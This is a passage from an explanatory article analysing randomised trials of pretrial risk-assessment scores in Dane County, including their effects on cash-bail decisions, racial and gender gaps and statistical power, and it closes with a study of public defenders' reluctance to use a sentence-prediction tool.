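Neither version of the paper found that showing the score significantly changed the judge's errors for white or non-white defendants, or for men or women. The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper also allow a comparison of how often each group got cash bail:

| Group | Cash bail, score withheld | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 122 of 447 (27%) | 116 of 441 (26%) |
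| White | 116 of 496 (23%) | 127 of 507 (25%) |
| Men | 197 of 747 (26%) | 210 of 744 (28%) |
| Women | 41 of 196 (21%) | 33 of 204 (16%) |

The gap between non-white and white defendants shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3, but the margin of error on that change is about 8 points, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on racial disparity in either direction.

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12. This change could also be due to chance, but Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence of a real effect. They sorted defendants into three types: safe people, who would not offend whatever the judge decided; preventable cases, who would offend only after a lenient decision; and risky people, who would offend either way. The score seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women of every type and stricter with riskier men. But sorting people this way requires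 assuming that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's conduct. The researchers acknowledge that this is doubtful, because the judge sometimes heard about jobs and families that the data leave out. The 2025 method does not need this assumption.

Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The increase was clear for non-white defendants but uncertain for white ones. The judge's departures from the tool may therefore have narrowed a racial gap that strict compliance would have created, as call workers' decisions did in Allegheny County. But a significant result for one group and an uncertain one for the other does not establish that the effect differed between them.

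### What the null result can bear

The Dane County trial was too small to detect a useful improvement, although Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise. Among people with signature bonds, police rearrested 29.9% of those whose judge had not seen the score and 28.7% of those whose judge had, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimated that judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Even if showing judges the score had eliminated an error of that size, the trial would probably not have detected the improvement.

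The effect was also bound to be small, because the score changed so few decisions. If it altered 5.6 decisions in 100, the net rise in agreement, and 60% of those changes were for the better, errors would fall by only 1.1 per 100 defendants. A trial would need about 40 times as many cases to reduce its margin of error to that level. The full Dane County data, with about 4,700 cases, would reduce the margin from 7 points to between 4 and 5.

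Showing the score selectively would not have helped much either. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found would show it only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new crime, as well as a flag for violence. Compared with never showing the score, this would cut errors by one percentage point.

Other features of the trial limit how far its result applies. It took place in one county, and the papers refer only to "the judge" and give no results for individual judges. Angelova and colleagues found that judges vary in how well they use a tool, so a different judge could have produced a different result. The same judge also handled cases with and without the score. If seeing scores changed the judge's unaided decisions, as it changed people's first forecasts in the laboratory, the comparison understates the score's effect. The researchers found no sign that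 one case's assignment affected the next decision, but gradual learning over a year would be harder to detect.

The choice between signature bond and cash bail is also a coarse measure, because a score might change how long people spend in jail without changing this choice. In the group whose judge did not see the score, 53 of the 238 people with cash bail had a new arrest, and most of those 53 had presumably paid and been released. However, Imai and colleagues separated small from large sums and found that bail of more than about $1,000 was almost equally common in both groups (106 and 113 cases).

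The null result from Dane County does not show that risk scores are harmless elsewhere. The judge there was free to ignore the scores, whereas Kentucky's judges had a lenient default, which they overrode more often for Black defendants.

### Other trials

Imai and colleagues promised an analysis of the complete Dane County data, but it does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. No other randomised trial of the PSA appears to have reported results. The earlier Manhattan Bail Project and Philadelphia Bail Experiment tested bail guidelines, not algorithmic scores. There also seems to be no randomised trial of how SAVRY affects court decisions, or of whether judges who see an assessor's summary rating decide better or more equally than those who do not.

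In a different experiment, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, offered public defenders, the state-funded lawyers for people who cannot afford one, a tool that predicted a client's sentence rather than the risk of reoffending. An email from David Abrams, reproduced in the blog post *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (Simple Justice, 2016), apparently describes the same project at the planning stage. He wanted to choose at random which lawyers would get the software first and which would show its predictions to clients. He thought it could help less experienced lawyers and persuade sceptical clients that an offer was good.

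The lawyers used the software so little that Abrams and colleagues could not measure its effect on sentences. If one lawyer in ten uses a tool that shortens their clients' sentences by two months, the average sentence across the whole group falls by only 0.2 months. Detecting a difference that small takes about 100 times as many cases as detecting a two-month difference.

The lawyers did not use the algorithm, although they had expressed strong interest beforehand and it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested that this was because they were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the tool would help. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they knew (the "broken-leg" argument), even where its forecasts were better than theirs. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced their trust.
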